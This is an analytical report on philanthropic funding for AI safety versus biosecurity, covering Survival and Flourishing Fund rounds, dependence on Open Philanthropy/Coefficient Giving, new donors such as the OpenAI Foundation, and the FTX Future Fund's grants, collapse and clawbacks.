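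*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classified the 89 organizations recommended that year according to their work over the previous two years. Those that clearly worked mainly on AI received $28.2 million, and including those that did some AI work raises the total to $30.6 million. The midpoint, $29.4 million, is 86 percent of the round. By the same method, biosecurity received between $2.3 million and $2.9 million, or about 7 percent.

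The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists so few biosecurity grants that we can check this range by adding them up. The minimum is exactly the sum of two grants: $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, and $754,000 for SecureBio. Adding $565,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and $60,000 for Panoplia Laboratories, which researches antiviral drugs, gives exactly the maximum. SecureBio receives SecureDNA's money on its behalf, so one charity handled most of the fund's biosecurity giving.

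Biosecurity's share depended heavily on who was judging, and a different panel could have doubled it or nearly eliminated it. The six recommenders on the fund's Main Track directed about 15 percent of their $15 million to SecureDNA and SecureBio. The three on the Freedom Track directed almost as much money overall but gave the two organizations only $77,000, less than 1 percent of their total. The Fairness Track gave them nothing.

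About $9.7 million of the 2025 money may never be paid, because it consisted of matching pledges that Tallinn pays only if other donors contribute too. The grants to SecureDNA and SecureBio had no such condition. If none of the matching pledges had been paid, biosecurity's share would have risen to about 10 percent, but only because AI groups would have received less.

It is hard to tell whether biosecurity's share of the fund's grants is rising or falling. A rougher count of the 2024 round puts that share at 3 percent, or $591,000 of $19.4 million. But this excludes a $1.1 million grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which works on both AI and biosecurity. Counting the whole grant as biosecurity would raise the share to 9 percent, above the 2025 figure.

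Other catastrophic risks seem to have lost more. The 2025 count records its author's impression that the fund used to support a wider range of causes, including nuclear risk, but the author had not studied earlier years as closely. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which plans for global food shortages, received $113,000 in the 2024 round and $30,000 in 2025.

In 2026, Tallinn contributed $34.1 million to the main round, almost the same as the year before. The round grew because Dustin Moskovitz joined as a second donor and supplied $29.0 million. Nearly half of the round's money therefore came from the person who provides most of Coefficient Giving's. The fund still uses its own recommenders, so an applicant Coefficient Giving turns down can get a second opinion, but the two funders are less financially independent of each other than they were.

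The Freedom Track was also the largest in 2026, at $31.2 million against $13.5 million for the Main Track. If each track had kept its 2025 preferences, SecureDNA, SecureBio and similar groups would have received about $2 million, or 3 percent of the round. This is only an illustration, since those preferences may have changed. The fund also added smaller rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, but none for biosecurity.

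### Funds for smaller donors and smaller projects

The Long-Term Future Fund gave just under $35 million from 2017 until it closed in August 2026, an average of about $43,000 per grant. Its grantmaking had already slowed. Through 2024 it gave $5–6 million a year across 100 to 200 grants, but its public database lists only 20 grants worth $1.2 million for 2025. The outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related projects.

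The fund had about $3.7 million left. It set aside roughly $2.8 million for existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors share a panel of evaluators. The other $0.9 million went to the fund's replacement at EA Funds, the Transformative AI Fund.

The new fund's managers exclude most biosecurity work because they see fewer opportunities there and have limited expertise in it. They do not argue that biological risks are unimportant, so the policy could change if they hired a biosecurity specialist. For now, people with small biosecurity projects unrelated to AI have one fewer funder to apply to.

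BlueDot Impact has taken over part of this role. By November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million to people and projects in AI safety and biosecurity, almost all of it that year. It also lists ten projects, all in biosecurity, that it wants someone to start with its seed funding. But BlueDot depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, so Coefficient's money often still funds small biosecurity grants even when someone else awards them. In 2025 Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, more than a third of the $71 million BlueDot has raised.

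Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds, directed more than $75 million to all causes in 2025. More than $60 million of that went to AI safety, which leaves roughly $15 million for everything else. Longview has active funds for AI and nuclear weapons policy but none for biosecurity, so biosecurity's share was probably well below $15 million.

Longview is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, a pooled fund for catastrophic risks from new technology. According to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, 2,171 donors gave it $1.5 million in 2025, or about $690 each. At that rate, small donors to either cause could not have replaced Open Philanthropy, but they provided money that no single person could withdraw.

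### Measuring all biosecurity philanthropy

In 2024, a researcher under contract for Open Philanthropy estimated that all biosecurity philanthropy totals about $1 billion a year, with only about 4 percent from funders in effective altruism. This differs from the figures above, which suggest that biosecurity has almost no donors besides Open Philanthropy.

The project took about 40 hours, most of them spent listing funders. The researcher searched Google for terms such as "far-UVC" and "bioterrorism" together with words such as "grant" and "foundation," and read the first five to ten pages of results. This produced a list of more than 100 foundations. The researcher then used grant lists and annual reports to make a low and a high estimate of each foundation's annual biosecurity spending. The low estimates added up to about $780 million and the high ones to about $1.6 billion, with a midpoint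 of $1.2 billion.

Four funders dominate that total:

- The Wellcome Trust, a British health research charity, spent about $370 million.
- The Gates Foundation spent about $330 million.
- The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for vaccine development, spent about $180 million.
- The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish foundation, spent about $110 million.

Gates also funds CEPI, so adding the two can count the same dollars twice. The researcher assumed complete overlap for the low total and no overlap for the high one.

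The researcher then checked the result with a top-down estimate, which took worldwide philanthropy for public health and assumed that 1 percent of it went to biosecurity. The 1 percent was based on the share of US and British government health budgets spent on biosecurity, rounded down because most countries spend less. This estimate came to about $1.3 billion, which became the new upper limit. The midpoint between $780 million and $1.3 billion is about $1 billion.

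Funders in effective altruism accounted for about $43 million, or 4 percent, of this $1 billion. Open Philanthropy spent about $30 million a year, Effective Giving (which advises major donors) about $10 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $1.7 million, and Founders Pledge $1 million.

Readers found two errors. The researcher had counted a funder's full budget once for every area it supported when dividing the money among types of work. After the correction, about 4 percent still went to work on the worst risks, and far more went to vaccines, disease surveillance and research into how pathogens cause illness. The researcher had also mistaken a five-year, $88.2 billion US budget request for one year's government spending, and replaced that figure with an estimate of $24.3 billion for 2023. Neither correction changed the $1 billion total for philanthropy.

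The researcher was about 70 percent confident that the true total was between $500 million and $2 billion. The definition of biosecurity is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Including research on antibiotic resistance and ordinary infectious diseases makes the field look well funded, although much of that work would do little against an engineered pandemic.

### Who pays for work on the worst biological risks

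The researcher also thought that effective altruist funders supplied more than 80 percent of the philanthropic money aimed specifically at GCBRs. A reader had suggested the calculation. If this work receives at most 5 percent of biosecurity philanthropy, and effective altruist funders supply 4 percentage points of that, their share is at least 80 percent.

This calculation is weaker than it looks, partly because the 5 percent limit was a guess. A limit of 10 percent would cut the minimum share to 40 percent. The 4 percent figure was also partly circular, because the researcher had measured spending on the worst risks by adding up the budgets of effective altruist funders. A foundation outside that group was unlikely to be counted, even if it paid for the same kind of work.

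Better evidence comes from the organizations themselves. The researcher had trouble finding GCBR work outside effective altruism except at policy institutions such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. All three had received money from Open Philanthropy, and the Commission produced its most relevant work around the time of those grants.

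If effective altruist funders did supply at least 80 percent of GCBR philanthropy, Open Philanthropy alone supplied at least 56 percent, because it accounted for 70 percent of the effective altruist money. Its share would be 70 percent if there were no funders outside effective altruism. In biosecurity as a whole, its share was only about 3 percent.

The more relevant figure depends on how much general work helps in the worst cases. One reader argued that vaccine research and stronger health systems also reduce GCBRs, so the field is less neglected than the 4 percent figure suggests. The researcher replied that most funders plan for a narrow range of natural outbreaks and could overlook other threats however much they spend. Both can be right, since a faster way to make vaccines would help against many engineered viruses but would not stop somebody from ordering dangerous DNA.

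### Comparing dependence on Open Philanthropy

A field depends on one donor to the extent that its work would stop if that donor left. The donor's share of the field's money is the easiest measure, but it is incomplete because other donors might fill the gap. A field that gets 70 percent of its money from one donor is safer if another donor could quickly double its own giving.

The table compares the two fields in 2025. It excludes government spending and AI companies' own safety research, and it counts only biosecurity work on the worst risks. Recent totals are missing for Effective Giving and Founders Pledge, so the table uses the 2024 estimate for both.

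| | AI safety | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $351M | $65M |
| Other funders with known totals | about $151M | about $14M |
| Open Philanthropy's share | 70% | 83% |
| Largest other funder | Longview, $60M | Effective Giving, about $10M |

The AI column is based on the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Besides Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the larger funders it lists include Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that gave about $30 million, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools several donors' money to fill urgent gaps and gave about $15 million.

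Both shares are probably a little too high because some donors are missing. If effective altruist funders supplied only 80 percent of GCBR philanthropy, Open Philanthropy's share of biosecurity would fall from 83 percent to about 66 percent. We therefore can't be sure which field depended more on Open Philanthropy in 2025. But AI safety clearly had more money from other sources. To replace Open Philanthropy's grants, the other AI safety funders would have had to give a little over three times as much, and the other biosecurity funders nearly six times as much.

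Depending on Open Philanthropy also isn't quite the same as depending on Good Ventures, because the other donors who work with Open Philanthropy might keep giving if Good Ventures changed its priorities.

### The 2025 appeal for more AI safety donors

In October 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) publicly asked more philanthropists to fund AI safety. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) described grants from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding.

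Part of the argument was that Good Ventures chooses not to fund some promising work. For example, some conservative groups that could influence AI policy may be a poor fit for Good Ventures. Who the donor is also matters more in policy work than in work such as distributing medicine. A right-of-center group benefits from having right-of-center donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from having European ones.

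Many of Open Philanthropy's top grantees also wanted less than half of their money to come from one source. Suppose a group has $1 million from other donors and will accept no more than that from Good Ventures. If another donor gives $100,000, the group can accept another $100,000 from Good Ventures, so its budget rises by about $200,000 if Good Ventures wants to give more.

Open Philanthropy also admitted in the appeal that it had been slow to recognize that better AI models made technical safety research more valuable, and said it was glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been supporting some of it. Even small independent funders are useful because they can support work that the largest donor has misjudged.

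For these reasons, Open Philanthropy said it could usually find grants for outside donors that were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal dollar in AI safety. Outsiders can't easily check that range, and Open Philanthropy had an interest in attracting donors to its advisory service, which already worked with more than 20 people giving significant sums to AI safety. But the argument about matching and political identity doesn't depend on the exact number.

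The appeal estimated that philanthropists gave $9–15 billion to fight climate change in 2023, about 20 times as much as they gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the record. Open Philanthropy's official $168 million for 2024 would then be only 22 to 37 percent of the total, so funding would not be highly concentrated. The other known funders were too small to account for the difference. That year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund reported $41 million for all causes, and Longview directed less than half of the $60 million it directed later. The estimate probably used a much broader definition of AI safety.

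### Where new donors have gone

AI safety has attracted many more donors since the appeal, although some had started giving earlier. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from well over a dozen donors in several countries, planned to raise or direct about $100 million in 2026. The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years. Lightcone Commons expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round, some of it from Tallinn and Moskovitz.

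If every funder in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* meets its 2026 estimate, the total will be about $1.85 billion, and Coefficient Giving's $1 billion will be 54 percent of it. Without the OpenAI Foundation's estimated $250 million, the share would be 62 percent. Some grants appear twice in these totals, and several of the estimates are targets. Even so, AI safety seems to be growing less dependent on Coefficient Giving, although Coefficient Giving's own budget has nearly tripled.

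Biosecurity has fewer new donors, and most of them are interested in AI. The Hewlett Foundation gave University of Virginia researchers $3.4 million to study whether AI models' test scores match what they can help people do in a real biology laboratory, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026). OpenAI chose the Nuclear Threat Initiative from more than 400 applicants for one of 14 grants. Scientific American reported that the money would pay for an international system to share information about biological threats from AI.

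A few donors still support biosecurity for its own sake. Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant* records that Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, advised another donor to give the Johns Hopkins center $1,076,000 to spend on any of its work. That was only about a twentieth of Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant to the center.

Coefficient Giving's commitments up to about September make up an estimated 81 percent of the 2026 biosecurity total, almost the same share as in 2025. This estimate assumes that the older donors repeat their earlier giving, and it includes the Hewlett grant and a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation. The new donors have roughly kept pace with Coefficient Giving's growth, but they have not made biosecurity much less dependent on it.

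### The OpenAI Foundation's pledges and grants

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could become the second major funder of both causes. In March 2026 it pledged to grant $1 billion within a year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*). The pledge covers several programs, but only one, AI resilience, deals directly with catastrophic risks.

The OpenAI Foundation placed biosecurity inside that program, alongside the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on children. Its biosecurity plans cover natural outbreaks as well as ones that AI helps cause. Biosecurity therefore competes with AI safety for the program's money, much as it does in Open Philanthropy's long-term bucket. In July 2026 the foundation named Dan Wattendorf head of bio-resilience, which gives biosecurity its own advocate within the program.

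In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalizing more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but by November it had not published the list, so we can't tell from the total how it divides its money between AI safety and biosecurity. By late September, it had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all programs and paid out nearly $200 million. The $1 billion goal counts approved agreements, so the foundation could meet it long before recipients have all the money.

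Much of the money has gone elsewhere. In December 2025 the foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 community organizations, and it later added $9.5 million (OpenAI Foundation, *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, 2026). It is also supporting more than $125 million in grants for open scientific datasets, which *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes as part of a program to understand and cure diseases. Some of that data may help with pandemics, but it would be a mistake to count the whole amount as biosecurity.

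The clearest biosecurity grant is $17.2 million for SecureBio's detection team, which looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* explains how the team will use the money. Over the next year, the team aims to cut the time between collecting a sample and getting a usable result from fourteen days to three, mostly through faster transport, automated laboratory work and better data processing. It also plans to collect swabs in three more cities and hire outsiders to look for ways an attacker could avoid detection.

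Coefficient Giving had already helped SecureBio build this system, so the new grant made an existing project less dependent on one donor. It also created a possible conflict of interest, because another team at SecureBio tests OpenAI's models for biological risks. SecureBio restricted the grant to detection and keeps the two teams' leadership and budgets separate, so the money can't directly pay for the tests. But SecureBio as a whole still has a reason to stay on good terms with the foundation.

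### Contributions that are not cash

AI companies have also offered nonprofits help other than cash. Stan (2026) reported in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the British government was putting £100 million into the lab. The two companies are adding up to £200 million in credits and access to their models. These could help researchers who need to run AI systems, but they can't pay for salaries or respirators. Including the credits and access in grant totals would make biosecurity look much less dependent on Coefficient Giving than it is.

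AI safety has received similar offers. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing power, which it valued at $250 million over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

The table separates the main new commitments by how close they are to being grants.

| Source | Amount | Purpose | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $17.2M | Pathogen detection | Grant |
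| Hewlett Foundation | $3.4M | AI and biology | Grant |
| OpenAI Foundation | More than $130M | AI resilience, including biosecurity | Grants in preparation in June 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Up to £200M | AI and biology | Credits and model access |
| NVIDIA | $250M over five years | AI safety and security | Computing power |
| Anthropic's co-founders | 80% of each founder's equity | Not tied here to either cause | Personal pledges |

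### The Anthropic founders' pledges

The Anthropic founders' pledges could eventually matter more than everything else in the table. When the company filed to go public in October 2026, Fortune reported that its seven co-founders had each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. The amount will depend on the share price and when they sell or donate their shares. The pledges are general and don't commit them to AI safety or biosecurity, so none of the money belongs in either field's total until they make grants.

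Nan Ransohoff, in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, estimated that wealth from AI could add $37–100 billion a year in intended giving. She expected much of the early money to support a safe transition to advanced AI, which would favor AI safety. But biosecurity receives so little funding that even a small share could transform it. One percent of her lower figure would be $370 million a year, more than twice what Coefficient Giving committed to biosecurity in the first eight months of 2026.

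## The FTX Future Fund: how it divided its grants and what its collapse did to each field

In 2022, AI safety and biosecurity briefly had a second very large donor, the FTX Future Fund. It opened in February and by June had awarded $132 million, including about $30 million to biosecurity and $20 million to AI, whereas longtermist funders usually give more to AI. The fund lost its whole staff in November, when the company behind it went bankrupt. Its collapse probably hurt biosecurity more than AI safety, but how much more depends on how we treat the fund's investments in vaccine companies.

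### How the fund gave money away

The fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, was one of the senior generalists at Open Philanthropy who shifted much of their time to AI in 2016. When a reader of the launch announcement asked how economic growth compared with AI or biosecurity, the fund's team replied that it had "a more robust interest in neglected existential risks, such as AI and bio."

The Future Fund's main goal for 2022 was to test ways of giving away large sums, and its June 2022 update described the early results. A three-week open call drew more than 1,700 applications, of which the fund supported 69, or 4 percent. Staff had hoped to attract company founders who were new to these causes, but most of the good applications came from people who already worked on them or belonged to the effective altruism community. Reviewing the applications took about twice as long as planned.

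The team was more enthusiastic about regranting, which gave outsiders budgets to fund projects they found. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* (2022) described a first group of 21 regrantors, with typical budgets of $250,000 to a few million dollars. By June there were more than 100. Staff checked each proposal mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and usually approved it within 72 hours.

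One regrantor came across a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student, and recommended paying him to work on biosecurity full-time. The fund approved the $175,000 grant within a day, which let him turn down a law firm and go to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. But more than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June.

Staff also chose 25 awards without an open call or a regrantor. These came to about $73 million, more than half of the fund's total.

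### The June 2022 accounting

The June update covers 262 grants and investments. The biosecurity category also included work on recovering from catastrophes, so some of its money may have gone to other risks.

| Area | Awards | Amount | Share of all money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | 61 | $34M | 26% |
| Biorisk and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | $30M | 23% |
| Artificial intelligence | 76 | $20M | 15% |
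| Other | 17 | $16M | 12% |
| Empowering exceptional people | 18 | $10M | 8% |
| Institutions for better knowledge and forecasting | 21 | $8M | 6% |
| Economic growth | 9 | $7M | 5% |
| Four smaller areas | 30 | about $6M | 5% |

The Future Fund made more than twice as many awards for AI as for biosecurity but gave AI a third less money. The average award was about $260,000 for AI and $1 million for biosecurity. AI awards often paid for one person's research, a summer program or a prize, while biosecurity awards paid for laboratory work, equipment and clinical trials.

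The split also depended on who chose the grants. The amounts for the three routes add up to slightly more than the totals because the fund rounded each figure.

| Route | AI | Biosecurity | Biosecurity's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 60 awards, $11M | 11 awards, $1M | 8% |
| Open call | 15 awards, $5M | 16 awards, $12M | 71% |
| Chosen by staff | 1 award, $5M | 3 awards, $18M | 78% |
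| All routes | 76 awards, $20M | 30 awards, $30M | 60% |

The regrantors gave overwhelmingly to AI, although almost half of that money probably came from a single $5 million award to Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant called Elicit. Staff said the open call worked best for biosecurity, where it introduced them to projects they might not otherwise have considered, including work on protective equipment, sterilizing surfaces and strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention.

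Biosecurity's lead might therefore not have lasted. The fund had set aside more than $100 million for regranting but had used only $31 million by June, and it had no plans for another open call in the following couple of months. If regrantors had kept the same preferences, AI would have received most of the new money going to the two causes.

### Investments inside the biosecurity total

More than half of the biosecurity money was probably not grants at all. *FTX grants*, a copy of the fund's public list from July 2022, contains 112 awards worth about $91 million. It doesn't label them by cause, but going by the descriptions, about $23 million was for pandemic work. Nearly $17 million of that was investment in private ventures:

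- HelixNano received $10 million to test a vaccine against all variants of COVID-19.
- AVECRIS received $3.6 million for a vaccine technology that would allow production in many places.
- Sherlock Biosciences received $2 million for cheap diagnostic tests, including paper ones that work without electricity.
- Piezo Therapeutics received $1 million for a new way to deliver mRNA vaccines.
- Michael Robkin received $200,000 to develop simple, storable protective equipment.

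Without these investments, the June total for biosecurity falls to about $13 million, less than AI's $20 million. The public list shows about twice as much in grants for AI as for biosecurity, roughly $12 million compared with $6 million. Neither comparison is exact, because the list is a month newer than the accounting and leaves out many awards.

One could include the investments because a company can build something useful against pandemics, and the fund chose these companies for that purpose. But an investor may get the money back, and other investors might have supplied it anyway. A better COVID-19 vaccine is also not closely related to the catastrophes that longtermist funders worry about most.

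### From $132 million to $160 million

Later reports often give the fund's total as about $160 million. The June update mentions about $25 million in further awards that staff expected to make soon, which accounts for most of the difference. Those awards would bring the total to $157 million, and a few more regrants over the summer could easily make up the rest.

Later counts also put AI at $30–32 million instead of $20 million, so AI would have received up to $12 million of the roughly $28 million added after June. Biosecurity would have ended almost level with AI if it received none of the other $16 million, and with $46 million, or 59 percent of the two causes' combined total, if it received all of it.

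These totals all count money awarded, not money paid. Some news reports described the $132 million as spent, but in November many recipients were still waiting for some or all of what the fund had promised.

### The Anthropic investment

Some totals for Bankman-Fried's support of AI are far larger, at about $530 million, because they include the roughly $500 million FTX paid for shares in Anthropic. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, FTX made the investment in 2021, before the Future Fund opened, and held about 7.8 percent of the company.

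Including the shares almost erases biosecurity from the record.

| What we count | AI | Biosecurity | Biosecurity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The June accounting | $20M | $30M | 60% |
| The same, without biosecurity investments | $20M | $13M | 39% |
| The later AI total, with biosecurity unchanged | $32M | $30M | 48% |
| The later AI total plus Anthropic | $532M | $30M | 5% |

The last row is not comparable with the others because Anthropic builds and sells advanced AI systems as well as doing safety research, and FTX received an asset in exchange for its money. The biosecurity investments are harder to classify because the Future Fund made them itself and included them in its own accounting. Excluding Anthropic only because it was an investment would also require excluding HelixNano.

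FTX's bankruptcy estate sold FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, some $800 million more than FTX had paid, according to EconoTimes' *FTX Estate's Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026). The proceeds went to the estate. The headline's $117.6 billion is 7.84 percent, FTX's old stake, of a possible $1.5 trillion valuation, and does not account for the new shares Anthropic has issued since.

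FTX's investment in Anthropic had looked like half a billion dollars for AI safety, but the proceeds from selling it went to FTX's creditors, and the investors who bought the stake made most of the gain. Shortly before Anthropic went public, Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* that the buyers included Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had once worked.

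### Pandemic money outside the fund

Bankman-Fried also funded political advocacy for pandemic prevention through Guarding Against Pandemics, a group his brother Gabe founded in July 2020. Diamond (2022), in *Before the FTX Collapse, SBF's Brother Invested Millions to Prevent a Pandemic*, found that the brothers and their network had spent at least $70 million on pandemic prevention since October 2021.

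| Purpose | Amount | Kind of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Future Fund biosecurity awards | more than $25M | Grants and investments |
| ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom | $5M promised | Grant |
| Democratic candidates, through Protect Our Future | about $28M | Campaign spending |
| A proposed California ballot measure | $12M | Campaign spending |
| Lobbying by Guarding Against Pandemics | more than $1M | Lobbying |

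These items total about $71 million, close to Diamond's total, if the $28 million includes more than $11 million spent on one congressional primary in Oregon. About $41 million of the $71 million, or 58 percent, was political spending. Adding the full amount to the Future Fund's awards would make biosecurity look much better funded, but most of the money paid for elections and couldn't have supported a laboratory or a policy institute.

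The political spending had achieved little by the time FTX failed. Carrick Flynn, the biosecurity researcher whom the brothers supported in Oregon, received less than 19 percent of the vote. Supporters of the California measure postponed it to 2024. Guarding Against Pandemics employed at least 26 lobbyists, but Congress had not enacted the pandemic plan they promoted. A pandemic expert told Diamond that the brothers seemed sincere but had no clear goals.

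### The collapse in November 2022

Bankman-Fried's companies had used FTX customers' money to support a sister firm, and customers could not get their deposits back. The Future Fund's staff resigned on November 10, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. The staff said there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*).

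In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues offered to answer grantees' questions in their personal capacities, though they could no longer promise anyone money.

University researchers were among those who lost funding. Reuters estimated that the fund had awarded more than $13 million to university projects, according to CryptoRank's *Academic world in panic as collapse of FTX leaves grants in jeopardy*. One recipient, Korbinian Kettnaker, told Reuters that he had to give up his doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge after his funding fell through.

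The fund had also given Stanford's Center for Innovation in Global Health $1.5 million to distribute as seed grants for preventing the next pandemic. Stanford took down its announcement of the gift, according to Devex's *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development*. Gabe Bankman-Fried resigned as director of Guarding Against Pandemics, and his interim replacement said the group's future was uncertain.

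Some organizations in both fields recovered well. The fund had awarded SecureBio $1.2 million to hire staff for DNA screening, early warning of pandemics and better protective equipment. SecureBio later won support from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the OpenAI Foundation. The fund had also awarded the Council on Strategic Risks $400,000 to work on international cooperation against biological threats, and the council later received a much larger grant from Open Philanthropy.

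On the AI side, Ought turned Elicit into a separate company in 2023. Longview Philanthropy had received the Future Fund's largest award, $15 million to make its own grants in nuclear policy, global priorities research and other longtermist causes. It later became one of the largest funders of AI safety.

We would expect these organizations to recover, because they had staff, a record of work and contacts with other donors. Students and independent researchers had far fewer of these resources. The Future Fund made 119 awards of less than $50,000, and many of the smallest went to people studying AI safety. Individual hardship may therefore have been more common in AI safety, even if biosecurity lost a larger share of its money.

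### Clawbacks

Grantees who had already been paid could be asked to return the money, even if they had spent it honestly. US bankruptcy law can let an estate recover gifts that an insolvent company made in the two years before it filed, because the company got nothing of equal value in return. The Future Fund was less than nine months old when FTX filed, so all of its grants fell within that period.

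Some researchers were trying to repay their grants before anyone could order them to, according to ABI's (2023) summary of Reuters' reporting. ProPublica (2022) said it would return the $1.6 million it had received of a $5 million grant from the Bankman-Fried family's foundation. It had planned to spend the grant on three years of reporting on pandemics and biological threats, and said it would continue that work with other money.

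In July 2023 the estate sued to recover about $71.5 million. The Block's *FTX administrators file to recover $71M* (2023) listed the FTX Foundation, the Future Fund's parent, and Latona, a life sciences fund. Between February and October 2022, Latona's money went to companies such as Lumen Bioscience and GreenLight Biosciences. Only $3.25 million of the disputed sum was a donation, and most of the rest was investments and advance royalties. The case is therefore weak evidence of how much the estate recovered from ordinary biosecurity charities.

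No single settlement covered all grantees. In late 2023 Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to pay the estate about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022. Most of that money had supported the effective altruism community as a whole, so we can't assign the loss to either AI safety or biosecurity.

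### Open Philanthropy's emergency process

Open Philanthropy had no money invested in FTX, but its staff suddenly had many more funding requests to consider. In November 2022 it invited applications from Future Fund grantees working on AI risk, biosecurity or building the longtermist community. Grantees could apply if promised money had not arrived, or if they had received money and wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors.

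The application form was short, and applicants could attach what they had already sent to the Future Fund. Staff planned to answer urgent requests first and most others within six weeks, but they did not promise to replace lost grants. They would judge each project by its expected effect on the long-term future, giving some weight to continuity, and expected to reject some applications, possibly a sizeable fraction.

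A reader suggested that Open Philanthropy could insure grantees against clawbacks, which might cost less than replacing all their money. Another reader replied that insurance could make lawsuits more likely, because the estate would have a stronger reason to sue a small charity if a rich foundation would pay. Open Philanthropy staff said they did not expect to offer insurance.

Five months later, someone asked on the same forum page how many grants the program had made and how much they were worth, but got no reply. Open Philanthropy wrote in its review of 2023 that it had helped some of the organizations left without funding, and that the process had led to strong opportunities across its work on catastrophic risks. It did not say how much went to each cause, so we can't tell whether the emergency grants favored AI or biosecurity.

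### The higher funding bar

The collapse also made it harder to get an ordinary grant. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI, biosecurity and effective altruism community-building that November. It still honored existing commitments and made some urgent grants.

Karnofsky gave three reasons for raising the funding bar. With FTX gone, more good projects would be competing for Open Philanthropy's money. Its available capital had also shrunk, partly because Meta's share price had fallen, and by the end of the year that capital was about half its earlier value. Finally, more people were working on these causes, so applications would have increased even without the bankruptcy.

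The pause ended around the turn of the year. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) describes how staff set the new funding bar. Team leads ranked nearly all the grants their teams had made over the previous 18 months. Karnofsky merged the rankings into one list, which also included some grants by FTX-associated funders, and divided it into tiers.

Staff then calculated how much they could spend each year. If investments earn 5 percent a year after inflation, a funder can spend about 8 percent of its initial capital annually for 20 years, or about 5.5 percent for 50 years. Staff compared these budgets with the cost of funding each tier and everything above it. They decided to fund tier 4 and above, and tier 5 only under certain conditions, such as when a grant would be quick to investigate.

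About 40 percent of the money Open Philanthropy granted to longtermist projects over those 18 months would have met the main standard, and about 70 percent would have met the looser one. Karnofsky suggested 55 percent as a reasonable middle estimate. He called the process messy and said it relied heavily on intuition.

Although Open Philanthropy had raised its bar for grants, Karnofsky expected total longtermist funding to stay flat or rise, because other funders had left so many good projects without money. If Open Philanthropy had spent $100 million under the old bar and kept the same budget, only $55 million worth of its old grants would qualify under the new one. The other $45 million would shift from existing grantees to former Future Fund grantees and new applicants.

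Under the bar, AI and biosecurity grants went into the same ranking, with no budget protected for biosecurity, although the merged list mostly followed each team lead's judgment. Readers asked Karnofsky to publish the tiers, which would have shown how each cause's grants ranked. Others worried that people would treat the tiers as grades for whole organizations. The published percentages cover all longtermist grants together, so the pass rate for biosecurity could have been well above or below 55 percent.

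### Grants in 2023 and 2024

Open Philanthropy's funding did not recover quickly for either cause. Its grants for catastrophic risks did not increase much in 2023, and it spent the year hiring more grantmakers instead. AI grants in the public database fell by more than a third that year, and there is no comparable total for biosecurity.

That year the AI team issued two new requests for proposals, one to study the effects of language models and one to test AI agents. The second led to its benchmark grants of 2024. The biosecurity team issued a new request for information about far-UVC light, which offered no money but might lead to grants later.

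By early 2024 Open Philanthropy planned to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years while keeping its higher bar for grants. Staff estimated that the pool of grants above the bar had been growing by about 50 percent a year. At that rate the pool would double in less than two years, so they could carry out the plan without accepting weaker projects. Most of the 2024 money for AI safety and biosecurity went to AI.

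### Whether biosecurity lost more

We can compare the losses with what each field received in 2022 from its other main donor, Open Philanthropy. It gave at least $72 million to AI that year. For biosecurity we use its 2016–2023 average of about $21 million a year, because the available count for 2022 covers only part of the year.

| | AI safety | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Future Fund awards, 2022 | $32M | $30M |
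| Open Philanthropy grants, 2022 | $72M | about $21M |
| Future Fund's share of the two | 31% | 59% |
| The same share without biosecurity investments | 31% | 38% |

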